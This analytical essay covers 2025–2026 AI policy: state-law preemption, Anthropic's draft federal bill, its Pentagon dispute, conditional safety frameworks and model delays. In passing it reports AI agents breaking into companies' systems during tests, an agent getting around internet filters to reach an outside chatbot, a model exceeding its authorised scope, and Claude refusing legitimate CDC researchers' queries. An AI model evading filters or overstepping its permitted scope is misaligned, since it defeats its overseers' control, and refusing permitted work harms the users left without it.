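In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years without setting national safety rules in its place. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported the ban. OpenAI had also asked for federal policy to override state laws. Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

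The dispute returned in June 2026, when President Trump was urging Congress to override state rules. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a 269-page bipartisan draft that would have overridden certain state laws in exchange for mandatory outside audits of frontier developers. Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

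OpenAI published its own federal framework that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger or who should measure it. A law with those priorities would free OpenAI from state rules immediately and leave their replacement for later.

### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

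In his June essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. Independent evaluators would test each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas.

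The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, so the largest companies, including Anthropic, would face the heaviest fines. The power to block models would apply to Anthropic too, and Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism. Days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any of the process he had described.

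OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position after the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that it also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged reconsidering its position on some of them because AI had advanced so quickly. OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

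OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. Newsom signed two of them on the day of the announcement. One, SB 813, sets up a way to approve independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). The other, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors that takes full effect in 2029.

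OpenAI wanted the national rules to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size. It also said the rules should cover only a handful of leading laboratories, spare start-ups and researchers, and not restrict open models. These aims could conflict. If a small company published a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's, a rule based purely on capability would cover the company, but exempting it would leave the danger in place. OpenAI had not said which aim should take priority.

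### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill was weaker than the June essay had suggested. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could intervene.

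The figures resemble those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for. A requirement that the government prove such a risk in court before it can stop a model is much harder to meet.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer and users, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also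 never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

The draft would also have overridden parts of the state laws that Anthropic said it had helped to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

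Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for offices that had asked for it, and did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring developers can shut their models down. He also said that some members of Congress would not pass a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere.

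Bullock was kinder than most critics. He gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a fairly reasonable bill when other frontier developers had not, and thought the bill gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. Zvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* as also suggesting that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the government's shutdown power, which would be a reason to limit it. Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse after June. Zvi was harsher, and thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

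The draft supports the charge that Anthropic was looking after its own interests, but it doesn't fit Sacks's account of how Anthropic did so. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want expensive, licensed evaluators and a regulator that could easily block models. Cheap audits and a court reluctant to block models would help almost every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. The draft looks more like an attempt to get a mild national law before the states, or an unfriendly government, imposed something stricter. That is also a kind of capture, which Sacks overlooks when he warns about excessive regulation.

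### Too strict and too weak

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. If a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training as well as its release.

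The table compares the three sets of proposals.

| | June framework and essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises | Evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed private evaluators |
| Who can stop a model | The government, within four areas of risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, which could also stop training |
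| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports | States should be free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes, a point Zvi strongly supported. Anthropic had started applying some of the principles to itself, including a short delay before training its next model.

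Supporters of open models and light regulation had already rejected this approach. In August Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for testing and approval while China's developers carried on. He also wrote that Amodei believed frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believed it was "too powerful to centralize". Delays do real harm, especially to an open-weight developer trying to catch up, and nobody has yet built the testing system that Amodei wants. But Sacks's objection leaves open what the government should do about a model that would be dangerous if everyone had it.

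*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they did too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a pause or ban, partly because he fears an authoritarian state would get ahead. Zvi supported most of the principles but doubted they would be effective. Leading developers already test their models and use outside evaluators, so a law that only required them to continue would change little. He also expected a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being candid.

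OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Brockman had already helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a much milder law.

Amodei's position on state laws may soon conflict with Anthropic's interests. If Cimino is right that some members of Congress will insist on limiting state regulation, lawmakers may offer Anthropic a federal bill that limits it broadly. Such a bill would spare Anthropic from stricter state laws, as the company's October draft would have done. If Anthropic refused the bill, it would still face those laws, possibly with no federal standard.

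## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The state laws that Anthropic supported placed little burden on it, but its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 put far more at risk. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelling the company a risk to national security.

### From contract to ultimatum

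American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those exclusions were in place.

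In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), that wording requires AI to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

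In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, might prove critical to national defence. But he said today's models were too unreliable to control such weapons. He had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the models more reliable, and it had not accepted.

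Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

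### Should a supplier limit lawful military uses?

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress should make military policy because voters elect them and can replace them if they make it badly, whereas nobody elected Amodei. A company that sells fighter jets has no say over which lawful missions they fly. If every AI supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to check each company's policy as well as the law, and those policies could conflict.

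It can be hard to say whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person may be too slow. If a future version used a model like Claude, someone would have to decide whether it counted as a fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon has good reason not to leave that decision to a supplier.

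Officials also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But a commander can't know in advance what else a model will refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates this uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product.

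The argument is strongest on surveillance, because how much personal data the government may buy is a political question, and Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than Congress had set. It is weaker on autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was partly giving a manufacturer's opinion that its product wasn't fit for the job. The military can test weapons for itself, but it would be unwise to ignore that opinion.

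The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about authority. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could buy.

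Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended that step on CNBC in November. He said many military contractors develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two uses at issue in February.

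### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court. The table draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
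| Ruling | A California judge struck the designation down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Position in early December | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. The government had also conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it.

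The D.C. Circuit judges considered much the same events and reached the opposite conclusion about motive, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because of its public advocacy. They also thought that FASCSA could apply even if the supplier was not hostile, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself limit military operations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to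 agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in early December.

The Pentagon had meanwhile been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

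### What the designation means for other customers

Hegseth's original announcement could have severely damaged Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude and work for the military, so a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military.

The formal designation was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered Claude only when customers used it as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. For example, an aircraft maker might have to stop using Claude on a fighter jet's software but could still use it on an airliner's. According to Mondaq, even contractors doing military work have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

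The practical effect can be wider than the legal one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Claude, because the Pentagon or a larger contractor may ask them to certify that they don't use it. A small supplier might find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep two sets of tools. The ruling could also affect other American companies whose terms conflict with what the government wants.

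The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, about 0.7 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February. But in court statements in March, Anthropic's executives said the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They said that one customer had switched to a competing model, eliminating more than $100 million in expected sales, and that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial companies.

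Anthropic had to show the court serious harm, which gave it a reason to present high figures. It also wanted to reassure customers, and days earlier Amodei had told them that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both the figures and the reassurance could be accurate if nervous customers left without being legally required to. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit called the harm "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026) reports that Anthropic still claims to have lost billions in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. The most defensible estimate is a direct loss of up to $200 million over two years, plus a larger but unverified loss from customers who stayed away.

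### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, but added some limits. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and revised the terms on surveillance two days later.

| Issue | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's first wording | After the 2 March revision |
|---|---|---|---|
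| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, given today's models | The model will not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |
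| Enforcement | Contract terms | Cloud-only use, OpenAI's own filters, and cleared staff involved | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

OpenAI claimed that its protections were stronger than Anthropic's, and the claim had some merit on enforcement. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. OpenAI kept control of its filters and could update them.

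OpenAI's contract wording was weaker, especially on weapons. The weapons clause forbids autonomous use only where some rule already requires human control, so it adds little if no such rule applies. OpenAI said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, but the published wording gives a date only for the Pentagon's weapons directive and has no general clause freezing the rules. OpenAI also argued that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a drone over a network, although OpenAI's filters might catch this.

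The first surveillance clause drew the most criticism. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) criticized the company for offering no proof. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The revision addressed purchased data, the example Amodei had used, but words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still exempt data collected incidentally.

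The revision also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If officials could accept a limit on buying data they can legally buy, they didn't object to every limit stricter than the law. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

### Downloads, sales and staff

The public reacted immediately. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, American downloads of the Claude app rose 37 per cent on 27 February from the day before, and another 51 per cent on the 28th, when it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent that day, while its downloads fell 13 per cent.

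These figures don't show how much money moved. Sensor Tower didn't publish the baseline for the 295 per cent increase, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but it counted people who shared its messages as well as those who cancelled. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time.

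Anthropic's business sales also grew quickly. Its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by 6 April, and the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Little of this can be attributed to the dispute. Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, demand for its coding tool was already growing fast, and a Super Bowl advertisement had brought Claude to public attention that month. Sales might have grown faster without the designation. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) argued in July that the company's political isolation and its success were connected, but the timing alone can't establish that.

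Employees of competing companies supported Anthropic too. According to Townhall (2026), almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter urging both companies to refuse the same two uses. More than 30 employees of these companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing on 9 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon agreement. This support could help Anthropic recruit, though nobody has published figures showing that it did.

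### Principle or reputation

Anthropic's motive should be judged by what it knew on 26 February, before any of this happened. It knew it would probably lose the contract, and Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from every company that worked with the military. Suppose, using invented odds, that Anthropic saw a 10 per cent chance of losing half its $14 billion in annualised revenue. The expected loss was then $700 million a year, seven times what the contract could bring in. A company interested only in money would not have refused unless it expected the publicity to be worth more than that.

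Anthropic could have foreseen some benefits from refusing. Its reputation for caution attracted customers and staff, and some employees might have left if it had given in. It also had reason to think the law was too narrow to support Hegseth's broadest threat. But it could hardly have expected to reach the top of the App Store, or that its main competitor would handle its own announcement so badly. In an internal post that leaked in March, Amodei noted with evident satisfaction that the public saw Anthropic as the heroes. He wrote it after the backlash against OpenAI had begun, so it shows that he welcomed the publicity but not that he had planned for it.

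Anthropic's behaviour is also consistent with a sincere objection. The two exclusions were narrow and had been in its military terms from the start, and Anthropic kept them after OpenAI took the deal. It also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon switched suppliers. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic acts on principle than its support for mild state laws, even if the company eventually gained as much from refusing as it lost. Its clearest lasting loss is the military business, which has gone to competitors willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

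## Delayed models and safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept its two exclusions even after OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The major developers' safety frameworks are less firm, because by early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each given themselves some room to take fewer precautions if competitors were less careful. But OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models and training runs that year while competitors carried on.

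### Three conditional promises

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

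The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. For example, if five developers have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights from theft, a thief can steal one of the other four models.

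Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic refused that week to loosen a separate commitment.

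Safety promises that depend on rivals make the most sense when the risk is deliberate misuse. A criminal needs only one model that will help him, so if he can already download one, a second developer protects few people by withholding its own. That developer also loses customers and staff, which reduces its ability to do safety research or influence the rest of the industry.

The argument is weaker for accidents, because every careless developer adds its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, it falls to 7.8 per cent, even if the other four change nothing. In several of the worst incidents of 2026, models broke into other companies' systems during tests, and a competitor's carelessness does little to justify running such a test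 badly.

The clauses also let companies weaken their safeguards one after another. If one developer releases a model with weak protection, a second can relax its rules and cite the first, and a third can cite both, without any of them breaking its own policy. Each company also decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, or whether its own lead is significant. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem because they require the company to announce the change and stay more careful than the competitor it cites. But a company can meet these conditions and still have much weaker safeguards than it had promised.

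### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The table summarises the main delays. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives rewards for good results.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning meant for deployment, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
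| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models, September | A model gained internet access without permission | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No end date announced | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | No specific incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research |
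| Anthropic holds back new frontier models from general release, November | Its systems for detecting misuse needed improvement | Until they improve | Internal use, and sales of existing models |
| Anthropic stops using each new frontier model to improve later ones | Fear that AI development will outrun human control | 14 days per model | Safety work, and research with older models |

OpenAI described the August pause in its post *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, so the pause probably delayed OpenAI somewhat but didn't make it cancel a product.

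The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Pausing work with tools was a sensible response to either trigger, because an agent can't easily break into other systems without them.

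OpenAI also had practical reasons to stop. After the Hugging Face break-in it faced a Senate investigation, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order like the one Anthropic received in June. Stopping to fix a dangerous model is responsible, but a purely self-interested company would often do the same.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to release the model in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's incidents and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Many business customers would reject an agent that exceeds its instructions, so this was a commercial defect as well as a danger. But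 companies often sell software with known defects, and OpenAI stopped this model while competition was increasing, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Google restricted access to its first Gemini 4 model but did not announce a comparable delay, though it had no obvious reason to consider itself safer. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal.

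### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could cooperate in attacks that nobody had requested. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that some security experts called this scenario far-fetched.

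When people called for a pause as early as 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could examine models that deceived people and broke into computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities, which include better monitoring and testing, and research into what happens inside models.

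Amodei didn't ask for an open-ended halt. Under one possible system, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence that it had particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. This would slow a careless developer more than a careful one, which is fairer than making everyone wait the same number of months. It would also require tests that capable models can't recognise and cheat on, and Amodei said current testing needed to improve.

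OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. David Sacks replied that if Amodei believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei answers that the danger depends on who builds AI and how, so leaving the field to others would make things worse. His position is coherent, but it gives him a reason to stay in the race however dangerous it becomes. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

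In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can benefit from a joint slowdown because its competitors have less chance to overtake it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By his own account, joint pacing would do Anthropic little commercial harm, so his support for it is weaker evidence of the company's motives than a delay it undertook alone would be.

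### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no security incident had caused the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

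Anthropic is using the delay to repair its systems and reassign staff. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive model weights. It had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in all. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because the staff could still be doing safety work long after January.

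Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, however, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this would recover some of the lost time, "but far from all", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

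Some of the work also protects Anthropic's own business. Model weights are its most valuable property, and a competitor that stole them would get far more than it could by distilling Claude. A company with no interest in public safety might still spend six weeks protecting its weights. The alignment work is less obviously self-serving, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

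Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan account, collects less charitable explanations for the delay. One critic wrote on X that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and that it "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint". But Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in late October, describing it as a way to protect model weights. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure is better evidence than an essay. Anthropic also finished training several models between July and October, which doesn't suggest it was struggling to train them.

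The prospectus therefore supports Amodei's account of security, though Freedom Bunker's summary of the prospectus doesn't mention alignment. The company, which had delayed one model, also told investors that a continuous, overlapping release schedule was essential to staying at the frontier.

If Amodei is right that the leading developers are so close, Anthropic did more than its scaling policy required. The policy no longer commits the company to pause unless it has a significant lead, but Anthropic delayed anyway, without waiting for Google or OpenAI to promise the same. The delay is modest, but the company had said that this kind of act might be pointless if done alone.

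Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their essay on the same day as Amodei's, but Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI to go with it.

### Releases and internal use

Anthropic's pause on releases was narrower than it might seem. The company had launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News reports that Amodei said setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays". Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That accurately describes the September essay, which rejected a halt. But Anthropic can't expect outsiders to see much pacing when it released three major models in under two months.

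A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in late November that both companies had unreleased models much more capable than anything they sold. Keeping a model private helps if the main danger is misuse by criminals, but a private model may be just as dangerous as a public one if the danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Withholding the model may even increase the developer's lead, because only its own researchers can use it.

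Only one of Anthropic's November measures, a 14-day wait, is aimed directly at this problem. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research to make later models more capable. The company can use the model for safety work as soon as it is approved for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and calls the shorter one an experiment.

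Jeremy Howard proposed that the leading laboratory should not use its best model for frontier research. The wait is a similar restriction, but it lasts only two weeks. Anthropic's researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses only the new model's improvements over that one during the wait. Even so, two weeks of tests might reveal a serious flaw before the new model has written much of the code for the next one.

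### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work.

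METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had over the previous year and a half. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In June, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

The figure depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It was much less sure of its guess that AI assistance accounted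 for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

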